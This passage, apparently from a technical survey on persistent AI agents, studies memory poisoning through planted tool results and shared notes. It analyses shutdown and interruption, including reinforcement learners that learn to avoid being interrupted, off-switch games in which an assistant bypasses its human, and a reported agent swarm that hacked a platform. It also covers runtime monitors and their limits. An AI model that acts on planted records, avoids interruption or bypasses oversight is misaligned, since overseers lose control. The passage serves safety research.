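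CUPMem, which Chao and colleagues designed, makes this decision when new evidence arrives. A model looks for older records that the evidence might affect, including records on other subjects, and decides whether to keep each one, replace it, mark it as outdated or mark the present situation as unknown. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly by recognising outdated facts and rejecting false assumptions. The system was still worse at adapting its advice than Gemini with no memory system. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and the other models from early 2026, so current models may well score higher.

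### Confirmation habits that weaken through routine use

Suppose the clinic's manager answers eleven requests for approval with "fine, just order it". The agent might reasonably note that the manager finds the questions tedious. If it instead notes that the manager prefers not to be asked, it has turned eleven separate approvals into a general permission.

*When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary conversations lead to such notes. It used simulated 24-turn conversations on OpenClaw, an agent that keeps its memory and instructions in text files. Other versions of each conversation added one planted item, such as a misleading tool result. Each of four models had 350 conversations, covering every combination of seven situations, five kinds of help, two languages and five versions.

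They then rated the severity of the changes to each of the agent's changed files from 0 to 3 for each of weaker authorisation, wider use of tools and action with less supervision. They averaged the three ratings, multiplied the average by a weight from 1 to 3 for the file's importance, and added up the results for all the files. A long-term memory file, which has a weight of 3, would contribute 9 points if it had the worst rating on all three.

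| Model | Routine conversations | With the most harmful planted item | All versions, after StateGuard | Harmless changes that StateGuard reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.64 | 0.06 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.96 | 0.05 | 59% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 7.06 | 0.14 | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 4.96 | 0.03 | 61% |

The planted versions contained the same routine conversation, so the small differences suggest that the routine part accounts for most of the score. The researchers also extended 50 conversations from real users' chats. These scored lower but still produced risky changes with every model.

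The score measures what the agent stored, not what it later did. Xu and colleagues also reset the files after each conversation, so the study cannot show how far the habit drifts over months. When seven people rated 40 of the changes, the score had flagged 87% of those that a majority considered risky, but also many that they considered minor.

Xu and colleagues' remedy, StateGuard, has three models review the changes to the agent's files after each conversation, and reverses any change that at least two classify as dangerous. It missed only 4 to 5% of the dangerous changes and cost less than half a cent per conversation, but it reversed about half or more of the harmless ones. An agent's memory is much less useful if it loses that much of what the agent learns. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead. This would preserve more of the memory, though a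 manager who already answers "fine, just order it" may confirm these just as quickly.

### Planted records and spread between agents

An attacker can influence an agent's memory without having access to it, because the agent reads web pages, files and emails from strangers and may save something from them that it later treats as its own knowledge. *MemPoison* (2026) finds that planted records work across different models and memory systems. Defences that check records as the agent writes them are much less effective when the harm comes from several records combined, or from a record that has no effect until a particular situation arises.

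*MemoryDojo* (2026) tests five memory systems by adding one misleading item to a tool's output in an agent's first session. It then checks whether the memory keeps the item, whether the item spreads to other records and whether the agent acts on it.

A record can look harmless when the agent saves it, so the agent should check the record's authority again before acting on it. This check is much easier if the record includes its provenance. A supplier's email is a reasonable source for a price, but it cannot give the agent permission to spend money, however the agent later words its note.

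When agents share a memory, one bad record can affect all of them. Suppose the agents at three clinics share notes, and one agent wrongly records that a supplier accepts returns. The other two copy the note into their own summaries, and the claim then seems to have three independent sources. If each record kept its provenance, anyone could see that all three came from the same note. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which biased judgements in stored records carried over to later agents. The study found no share of biased records small enough to be safe.

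### How much research covers repair

Ding and colleagues labelled 435 works on persistent agents and related subjects by the stages and properties they address. Retrieval appears in 269 works and writing in 200, but auditing appears in only 88, forgetting in 66 and rollback in 27. Of the six properties, authority appears in the fewest works, 72, while mutability appears in 160. None of the works reports how often recovery succeeds after memory corruption, or what resources it requires.

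They started with 97 works and added 338 in fifteen rounds of searching, mostly for papers from 2023 to June 2026. In many rounds they searched specifically for work on authority, deletion and rollback, so the collection probably overstates how common these subjects are. It is also incomplete and may be missing papers that use unfamiliar terms.

The exact counts are uncertain. A second person labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first set of labels. The two agreed on 82% of the labels for stages and 74% of those for properties, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance. At least one of them marked 19 works as covering rollback, but both marked only 11. Still, such disagreements could hardly explain the tenfold gap between the number of works on retrieval and the number on rollback. The 27 works on rollback include all three kinds, so fewer than 27 deal with effects in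 the outside world. The counts also cover only research, not commercial products that can roll back an agent's memory.

### A pilot test

Ding and colleagues propose the Always-On Evaluation Protocol to test agents for these abilities. The tester sends a system a series of events, such as a restart, a deletion request or a withdrawn permission, and then asks it what is now true and what is now allowed. Each event includes details that ordinary notes often lack, such as a permission number that goes up whenever someone's authority changes.

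The protocol gives two scores. One counts the obligations the system met, such as blocking a task whose permission has lapsed. The other counts checks for leaks, such as whether a deleted address still appears. A system with no memory cannot leak anything, so a single score would overstate how well it performs.

The pilot used nine short series of events. The systems with memory, apart from a rule-based program, used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B.

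| System | Obligations met (of 15) | Leak checks passed (of 41) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program that applies the protocol's own rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Full text of events (three versions) | 7 each | 40 each |
| Extracted facts, in the style of Mem0 | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0 itself | 3 | 36 |

The three full-text versions differed in how they selected text, and one put every event into the model's input. They could usually identify deleted values, but not the current permission. Mem0 did worse because extracting facts removed details such as the permission number. In two of the nine series, it also retrieved a deleted billing address or an address from an untrusted source.

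In another test with recorded actions from simulated apps, the rule-based program met all 7 obligations and the other systems met 3 to 6. Each of the others also let an untrusted instruction through in one of the three recordings.

The test is small, and the rule-based program's perfect score shows only that a system can meet the obligations. Three other small models did no better than Qwen2.5-7B when they saw every event, but a much stronger model might work out the current permission from the text. Ding and colleagues have not tried adding permission numbers, a deletion list and trust levels to Mem0, so it is unclear whether Mem0 lacks only a few fields or whether extracting facts is itself the problem.

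### Is the lack of rollback a sensible choice?

Most stored state may be disposable, which could also explain why so few works cover rollback. Ding and colleagues again reply that this justifies neglecting rollback only for short-lived state. Their evidence includes the finding that agents can do worse with memory than without it. This supports keeping old versions of an agent's lessons, but it does not show that tracing every past decision would be worthwhile.

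Comparing costs can't settle the question until someone measures how well recovery works and how much it costs. In the meantime, the clinic could keep full records for permissions, payments and promises, and only a date and a source for everything else. If a minor note about pack sizes turned out to be wrong, someone could at least find out when the agent started using it and check the orders placed since.

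## Interrupting and shutting down a running agent

When the nurse notices in June that the agent has been ordering the wrong pack size of bandages, the clinic has to stop it from ordering more before anyone repairs its memory. Stopping it can be harder than it looks, even though a language model produces nothing unless the harness calls it. An overseer needs to know whether people can stop the agent and everything it has already started, whether an agent that learns from experience will learn to avoid interruptions, and whether the agent has a reason to leave the decision to stop to a person.

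Whether an agent accepts instructions to stop and whether people can actually stop it are separate questions. A chess program has no reason to defer to anyone, but anyone can turn it off. An agent that accepts every instruction to stop may still start running again at a scheduled time because nobody cancelled its timer.

### A robot that learns to stay indoors

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how interruptions affect what an agent learns. In its example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the walk, a trip outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort boxes.

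The reward function was correct, since the designers wanted the robot to fetch boxes, but the rescues changed the task it was learning. In other situations, an agent might learn to disable its stop button, or to seek interruptions if they lead to reward. Armstrong had earlier proposed giving an agent extra reward to compensate for an interruption. Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data would probably introduce a bias of its own.

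Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. Their scheme has three parts:

- an initiation function $I(h)$ between 0 and 1, which determines whether the history $h$ calls for an interruption, for example because an operator has sent a signal or the robot is at the edge of a cliff;
- an interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, such as "stop moving" or "step back from the cliff";
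- a number $\theta_t$ between 0 and 1, which caps the probability of an interruption at step $t$.

The *interruption operator* combines these with the agent's ordinary policy $\pi$, called the base policy:

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

$\theta_t$ is the probability that pressing the button interrupts the agent, not how often people press it. If the operator has pressed the button, so that $I(h) = 1$, and $\theta_t$ is 0.99, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability 0.99 and otherwise carries on.

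An agent that people always interrupt in some situation never finds out what would have happened there, and may never learn the best policy. The theory therefore allows some presses of the button to fail. The probability that a press works, $\theta_t$, can start below 1 but must approach 1 over time. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow is $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$, where $c$ is at most 1. With $c = 1$, about 7% of presses still have no effect after a million steps. A smaller $c$ makes the button more reliable but slows down exploration. If an agent already follows the best policy and has stopped learning, its button can work every time.

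### Acting as if no interruption will happen again

A base policy is *safely interruptible* if interruptions during learning do not permanently distort it, so that the agent eventually acts as if it will never be interrupted again. More exactly, the base policy must be asymptotically optimal, in either the strong or the weak sense, after any history the agent has produced with interruptions, assuming that no more follow.

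An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives can fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a two-state example and a discount factor of 0.5. In state $s_1$, action $b$ earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in $s_1$, while $a$ earns 1 and takes it to $s_2$. In $s_2$, $a$ also earns 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take $b$, which earns nothing.

Without interruptions, always taking $a$ is worth $1/(1 - 0.5) = 2$, and staying in $s_1$ with $b$ is worth $0.9/(1 - 0.5) = 1.8$. The best policy is therefore to take $a$. Now suppose an interruption happens in $s_2$ at least half the time. The first reward is still 1. The second averages at most 0.5, which discounting reduces to 0.25. Even if every later reward were 1, they would add only $0.25/(1 - 0.5) = 0.5$, so always taking $a$ is worth at most

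$$1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75$$

An agent that plans around interruptions therefore takes $b$ forever and never enters the state where people could interrupt it. It collects as much reward as any interruptible agent can, but it is not safely interruptible, because its base policy stays 0.2 below the uninterrupted optimum at every step. The clinic's agent would do much the same if it bought only from old suppliers because the manager had paused half of its negotiations with new ones.

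### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa does not

Whether a learning algorithm has this problem can depend on one term in its update rule. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, each of which is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it updates the estimate with

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

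where $\alpha$ sets how fast it learns. A similar algorithm, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with $Q(s',a')$ for the action $a'$ that the agent actually takes next.

Suppose the table in the two-state example holds the right values for an agent that nobody interrupts, which are 2 for $a$ in either state, 1.9 for $b$ in $s_1$ and 1 for $b$ in $s_2$. The agent takes $a$ in $s_1$, earns 1, arrives in $s_2$, and an interruption forces it to take $b$. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in $s_2$ and computes $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$, so its estimate for $a$ does not change. Sarsa uses the value of the forced action and computes $1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$. If the agent is interrupted in $s_2$ half the time, Sarsa's estimate for $a$ in $s_1$ drifts towards 1.75, which is below 1.9, and the agent starts to prefer $b$ there.

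Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa by updating it with an action drawn from its own base policy instead of the action forced by the interruption.

Both positive results assume that the agent observes the state, that there are finitely many states, and that the agent can reach every state from every other. The last assumption is the most awkward because an environment with irreversible actions violates it, and people often want a stop button to prevent something irreversible, a use Orseau and Armstrong mention themselves. A further theorem, which doesn't need that assumption, covers an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. But no computer could run that agent, and the guarantee is of the weak kind, which even an agent stuck in Hell can meet.

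Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of learning a table of values, can easily be made safe in the same way. Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses these methods. A persistent agent can also learn about interruptions without any training. If the clinic's agent writes "the manager pauses me when I contact new suppliers" in its notes, it may stop contacting them in the next run. This is closer to Sarsa than to Q-learning, because the note records what happened, including the interruption. The clinic could keep interruptions out of the notes, but then the agent would find half-finished orders and not know why they were left that way.

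Safe interruptibility also gives an agent no incentive to keep its stop button working. The agent acts as if it will never be interrupted again, so it assigns no value to having a working button.

### The off-switch game

An agent with a fixed goal has a motive to keep running even if it places no value on its own survival. As *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) puts it, in a line taken from Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The paper shows that an agent that is unsure what people want can have a motive to leave its off switch alone.

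In the game, a robot is considering an action that would be worth $U$ to a human. The human knows $U$, which may be negative, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once and bypass the off switch, which yields $U$. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the switch. The robot aims to maximize the human's utility.

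Say the clinic's agent is considering a bulk order of dressings. It estimates an 80% chance that the order would save the clinic 100 dollars and a 20% chance that it would lose 200, perhaps because the manager is about to close a treatment room. Ordering at once is worth $0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 200 = 40$ dollars on average. If the agent waits for the manager to decide, and the manager always decides correctly, the order goes ahead only if it would save money, so waiting is worth $0.8 \times 100 = 80$ dollars on average.

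In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^H(U)\,U\right] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

where $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. This is the earlier theorem about the value of information, with the human's decision as the observation. The decision has to depend on $U$ for this to work. If the human pressed the switch at random, like lightning, waiting would never be better than the best of the other two options.

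If the manager makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, however, waiting is worth $80(1-e) - 40e = 80 - 120e$. This beats ordering at once as long as she is wrong less than a third of the time. If the agent is instead 95% sure that the order is good, ordering at once is worth 85 and waiting is worth $95 - 105e$, so the agent does better to bypass her if she is wrong more than about 9.5% of the time. An agent that is certain has no reason to defer to a manager who sometimes makes mistakes.

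An agent is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. But an agent with misplaced confidence in its own judgment would reach the same conclusion.

They also analyse a more realistic human, who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

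$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

where $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because her decision depends on $U$, and this gain is larger when the robot is less certain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

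Making the agent as uncertain as possible would make it less useful. An agent with no idea what the clinic needs would willingly ask about every order, but it would propose the wrong orders. In a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy hint about the human's preferences, the human does best when the robot's uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but lowers the value of the result. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from, which is a problem for an agent choosing among 200 catalogue items.

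### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. The clinic's manager knows about the treatment room, but she doesn't know everything the agent knows, because it has read every price list.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side see only part of the situation. In their File Deletion Game, a human asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains code that is compatible with one version, and only the assistant knows whether this is legacy code (for 1.0) or modern code (for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following to both of them:

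| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code has an expected payoff of $(3-5)/2 = -1$, so she refuses. On version 2.0, the expected payoff is $(-1+5)/2 = 2$, so she agrees. The average payoff over the four combinations is $(-1+5)/4 = 1$.

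Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. A request then tells the human that the code is modern. She refuses it on 1.0 and accepts it on 2.0, and the average rises to

$$\frac{3 - 1 + 5}{4} = \frac{7}{4}$$

Garber and colleagues find that this is the only optimal pair of policies. Although the human is perfectly rational and the assistant shares her payoff, the assistant does better by bypassing her half the time.

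The assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, as in the original game, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, does not always make the assistant defer more.

In their counterexample for the human, there are three equally likely versions and two types of code:

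| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, she can't tell 1.0 from 1.1, and running code on these versions loses on average, so she allows it only on 2.0. The assistant then does best by always asking, which is worth $(3+3)/6 = 1$. If she sees the full number, the assistant does better by running type A without asking and asking only about type B. She can then infer from a request that the code is type B, and allow it on 1.1 as well as 2.0. This is worth $(1-2+3+3+3)/6 = 4/3$, while always asking would be worth only $7/6$. The extra digit is more useful to her when the assistant asks less often, because she can then learn the code type from its requests.

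The counterexample for the assistant is a tool that fixes bugs in code, which is equally likely to have few, some or many of them. Its repairs always help novice programmers, but they help experts only when there are many bugs and do harm otherwise. If the tool can distinguish all three levels, it asks first when there are few or some bugs and goes ahead when there are many, so it asks two thirds of the time. If it can only tell "few" from "more than a few", it asks only when there are few, which is a third of the time. Going ahead in the other cases annoys some experts, but asking every time would deprive others of useful repairs.

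Letting the agent explain itself solves the problem if it can pass on everything it has observed, because there is then an optimal pair of policies in which it always defers. But a limited channel can make the agent defer less than it would with no channel at all. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the assistant can observe three different things. It always defers if it can't send a message or can choose between three messages, but with two messages the games can be designed to make it defer arbitrarily rarely. In practice, the limit may be the reader's attention. The clinic's agent could attach ten pages of price comparisons to every request, but the manager would probably read only the first line.

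The same reversals occur when the human infers nothing from being asked, so they do not depend on her being unrealistically clever. In that case, giving her more information can even lower the payoff she shares with the assistant.

This isn't obviously bad for the human, since the optimal policies give her the highest payoff by definition. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out things people care about, and they don't know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. So the results don't establish that better-informed managers generally get less obedient agents, but they do mean a designer can't assume the opposite without checking.

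### What the games assume

Both games assume that the agent's payoff is the human's payoff, but training may well produce an agent whose payoff is slightly different. Suppose the clinic's agent values full shelves more than the manager does, and counts the bulk order as a gain of 50 dollars in the cases where it loses 200. By the agent's own measure, ordering at once is then worth $0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 50 = 90$ and waiting for a perfectly rational manager is worth 80, so the agent bypasses her because she would stop orders it values.

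Both games assume that human feedback is free. According to earlier work that Garber and colleagues cite, the main results depend on this assumption. $\Delta$ is the most that waiting for feedback can cost before acting alone becomes better. For the original dressings order, $\Delta$ is 40 dollars, so an agent with the right payoff should still order at 3 a.m. if a 50-dollar discount ends before the manager wakes up.

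The assumption that the human is rational is doubtful for reasons other than error. A manager who answers every request with "fine, just order it" gives the agent no information about whether to order. Waiting for approval is then worth exactly as much as ordering at once, and any delay makes ordering at once the better choice.

The assumption of a single round is probably the least suitable for a persistent agent, because it may see hundreds of the manager's decisions in a year. If it learns from them until the chance of a bad order has fallen from 20% to 1%, asking is worth only $0.01 \times 200 = 2$ dollars. This low value is sensible if the agent has learned her preferences correctly, but an agent that has learned them incorrectly would stop asking just as readily. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information in their game.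 If the agent has other sources, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself.

Pressing the switch in the game also cancels only one action, whereas shutting down the clinic's agent in June cancels everything it would have done until December. An agent that expects that work to be valuable has more to lose from a mistaken shutdown than from a mistaken refusal. Deference is also harder to guarantee over many rounds. Language-model agents don't explicitly calculate $\Delta$, so the games are more useful for deciding what designers should aim for than for predicting what current agents will do.

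### Microsoft's draft rule

A developer can also train a model to accept shutdown regardless of the expected gain from continuing. Microsoft proposed this in a September 2026 draft code of conduct for its MAI models. The code would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that the code would have a model fail a task rather than break a rule to complete it.

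Such a rule lets a person stop an agent that is confident and wrong, which is the case the off-switch game handles worst. But the agent also stops when it is right and the person is wrong, so it matters a great deal who may give the order. Orseau and Armstrong point out that their agent need only be interruptible in the ways its designers specify, not by anyone at any time. Microsoft's draft puts absolute constraints first, then the policies of the operator who deploys the model, then the user's preferences. The clinic would presumably let the manager and the nurses stop its agent, but not a supplier who emails "halt all orders from my competitors".

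The rule doesn't yet govern any model. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and plans to revise it before using it to guide development from 2027. Microsoft calls the code a "north star" rather than a guarantee of how its models behave now, and concedes that written objectives alone can't ensure alignment.

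Microsoft is also developing tests. The first set covers 15 behaviours, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek report on the code. One scenario checks whether a model halts a file transfer without reversing the completed steps on its own initiative. This seems the right default, because nobody requested a reversal and the person who requested the halt may want to inspect the current state. But the published examples are synthetic conversations, so they can test whether a model responds correctly to an instruction to stop, but not whether an always-on system actually stops, since much of that system is outside the conversation.

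### Stopping everything the agent has started

Suppose the manager wants to stop the clinic's agent while it is replacing a glove order. It has cancelled the order with the slow supplier and sent one to the fast supplier, but no confirmation has arrived. It has also started a helper agent to compare vaccine prices. If an engineer only kills the program that calls the model, several activities will continue.

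| What remains | What can happen next | What the clinic can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash recovery | The system treats the stop as a crash and resumes the run | Record the stop where the recovery program checks it |
| Event inbox | The supplier's reply at 9:30 starts a new run | Keep collecting events, but start no runs |
| Timers | The agent wakes on Friday for the stock count | Suspend the timers and list what they were for |
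| Helper agents | The helper goes on emailing suppliers | Make every agent check one shared stop signal before it acts |
| Permissions | Any copy of the agent can still place orders | Withdraw its access to the order forms and the mailbox |
| Standing orders | Twenty boxes of gloves arrive every week | Have a person decide which to keep |

A durable-execution system may be unable to distinguish an emergency stop from a crash. This problem is easy to overlook because crash recovery is normally an advantage.

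Helper agents make it harder to be sure that every agent has stopped, particularly if they can start helpers of their own. The Indian Express reports that a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Finding and stopping that many agents one at a time would be unreliable. Withdrawing their shared access works even when the list of agents is incomplete, but it also prevents them from finishing or cancelling their work.

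The glove order is in that position. If everything freezes at 9:10, the clinic has cancelled one order and may or may not have placed the other. Freezing could leave it with neither order, finishing risks a duplicate, and reversing needs the slow supplier's consent, so any of the three can be wrong.

In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, the interruption policy can be any policy, not just "do nothing". The clinic's policy could be to start no new transactions, look up the status of open ones, write the manager a list and end the run. This takes a few minutes, during which the agent still has access to the clinic's accounts. It is a good choice when the manager only wants to correct a pack size. If she suspects that an attacker has planted instructions in the agent's memory, she should cut off access immediately and have someone telephone the suppliers. The clinic therefore needs two kinds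 of stop and a record of open transactions that it can read without the agent's help.

Scheduled interruptions raise a different problem. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that people interrupt every night at 2 a.m. for an hour. The agent should prepare, for instance by not cancelling an order at 1:55 that it can't replace before 2:00. But a safely interruptible agent acts as if no interruption is coming, so it won't prepare. If it does take the schedule into account, it is planning around interruptions again, which led the agent in the two-state example to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong suspect that scheduled interruptions need a completely different solution.

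The agent's memory remains after any stop. When the clinic restarts the agent, it may read "gloves urgent, order from fast supplier" in its task list and order them again, because nothing in its memory shows that the manager intervened or why. Before the restart, someone should settle the open transactions, correct the note that caused the trouble, and add a record of the stop that names the manager as its source. The clinic can turn the timers and inbox back on last, because the inbox may hold a week of events, some of which people have already dealt with.

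Even after a permanent shutdown, someone has to take over the agent's open commitments. If the clinic buys a newer agent to do this and gives it the old one's notes, the new agent may also pick up the wrong pack size for bandages from them.

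## What can be checked about a run with no end

Before the clinic lets a new agent handle its ordering, it wants assurance about everything the agent will ever do. But at any moment, the clinic has seen only a finite part of the run, which is enough to expose violations of some requirements but not of others.

### Safety and liveness

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, they repeat its final state forever. A *property* is the set of runs that meet some requirement.

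A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, for example that the agent never spends more than the annual budget. A run that violates it does so at an identifiable step, and nothing the agent does later can make the run acceptable. If $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run $\sigma$, then $P$ is a safety property when

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

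where $\beta$ stands for any way of continuing the run.

A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the agent pays every invoice sooner or later. Whatever has happened in a finite part $\alpha$ of the run, some continuation still satisfies the property:

$$\forall \alpha\; \exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

Watching the agent can therefore never refute a liveness property. Even if an invoice has been open for eight months, the agent may still pay it tomorrow. The clinic can make the requirement refutable by setting a deadline. "The agent pays every invoice within 30 days" is a safety property, because a violation shows on day 31.

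Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the requirement that an agent only collects quotes until the manager approves a purchase, and that she eventually approves one, combines a safety property (only collecting quotes before approval) with a liveness property (eventual approval). Proving a safety property involves showing that every step preserves an invariant, while proving a liveness property usually involves finding a quantity that keeps falling and can't fall forever, such as the number of unpaid invoices ahead of a given one in a queue.

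### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studies monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most of the protection in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances. This limits the rules it can enforce:

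1. The rule must judge each run by itself. "Suppliers can't infer the clinic's budget from the agent's emails" is not such a rule, because it depends on what the agent would have written with a different budget.
2. If a partial run breaks the rule, the monitor must stop it, even if a later step would have put things right. That step might never come.
3. If a run breaks the rule, the monitor must be able to reject it after finitely many steps.

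Only safety properties meet all three conditions. With a liveness property, the monitor never has grounds to halt the agent, and halting it would prevent the good event anyway, such as the payment of an invoice.

Schneider describes these monitors as simple machines that change state with each step of the program. In one example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The clinic could forbid its agent to email outsiders once it has opened a patient's record. The monitor starts in the state "no record opened", moves to "record opened" when the agent opens one, and halts the agent if it then tries to email an outsider. For a persistent agent, the monitor's state must last as long as the agent's memory. Otherwise the agent could copy a patient's details into its notes in one run and email them in the next. The monitor must also recognise every way of sending a message, and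 Schneider warns that some may be deep inside the system.

Even some safety properties can't be enforced by a monitor that can only halt the agent. If a clinic has 30 days to pay an invoice and its agent hasn't paid by day 29, halting the agent won't prevent a missed deadline, because time still passes. The monitor could enforce a deadline of 30 agent steps, because a halted agent never takes a thirty-first. A monitor that can also take actions, such as paying the invoice itself on day 29, can enforce more properties.

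### How small risks add up

A language model usually meets a safety requirement only with some probability. If each step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 10,000 steps is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

At ten decisions a day, the clinic's agent takes 10,000 steps in less than three years.

Let $p_t$ be the chance of a violation at step $t$, given that none has happened before. The chance that none ever happens is the product of $1 - p_t$ over all steps. If every $p_t$ is below 1, this product is positive exactly when the sum of the $p_t$ is finite. A constant positive risk, however small, adds up to infinity over endless steps, so a violation eventually happens with probability 1.

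To keep the total risk below 1% forever, the clinic could spread it over the steps with

$$p_t = \frac{0.01}{t(t+1)}$$

because the fractions $1/(t(t+1))$ add up to 1. The permitted risk is then 0.5% at the first step, about 1 in a million at the hundredth and 1 in 10 billion at the ten-thousandth. Nobody can establish such small risks by testing, since showing a risk below 1 in 10 billion with 95% confidence would take about 30 billion trials without a failure. They have to come from something like a proof or a hard limit on what the agent can do.

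Still, judging a deployment over infinite time can be misleading. If the chance of a violation at step $t$ is $p_t = 0.01/t$, the sum is infinite and a violation is eventually certain, but the chance of one within the first million steps is only about 13%. For a deployment that will last ten years, a good bound over ten years is more useful than a guarantee over an infinite run.

Long-run risk depends on how failures at different steps are related, as well as on the per-step rate. Suppose one agent in 10,000 has a flaw that makes it fail at every step and the others never fail. The average risk per step is again 1 in 10,000, but the chance that a given agent ever fails is also 1 in 10,000, rather than 63%.

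### Alarms that can run forever

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If the clinic tests its agent every week with fresh data, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Pooling all the data so far doesn't solve the problem if the clinic keeps using the usual cut-off for a single test, because chance fluctuations will eventually cross it. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026), a paper on spotting AI-generated video, lists this as the error that newer methods are designed to prevent.

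These methods treat evidence as a gambler's winnings. Suppose the agent normally gets 2% of its orders wrong, and the clinic wants to know if the rate rises to 10%. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on every order. If a nurse finds the order wrong, the gambler's money grows by a factor of $0.10/0.02 = 5$. If the order is right, it shrinks by a factor of $0.90/0.98 \approx 0.918$. While the agent behaves normally, the average factor is

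$$0.02 \times 5 + 0.98 \times 0.918 \approx 1$$

so the gambler can't expect to make money. Let $M_t$ be the gambler's money after $t$ orders. Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that for any such process, which starts at 1, never goes negative and doesn't grow on average,

$$\Pr\left(\sup_t M_t \geq \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \leq \alpha$$

If the clinic raises an alarm when the gambler reaches 100 dollars, the chance that it *ever* raises a false alarm is at most 1%. Three wrong orders among the first five are enough to trigger an alarm, and so are four among the first 25.

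The bound holds at any *stopping time*. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that this is a moment one can recognise from the information available by then. The clinic may check after every order and stop when the evidence looks worst, and the 1% bound still holds. The orders needn't be independent, as long as the chance of a wrong one is never above 2%, whatever came before.

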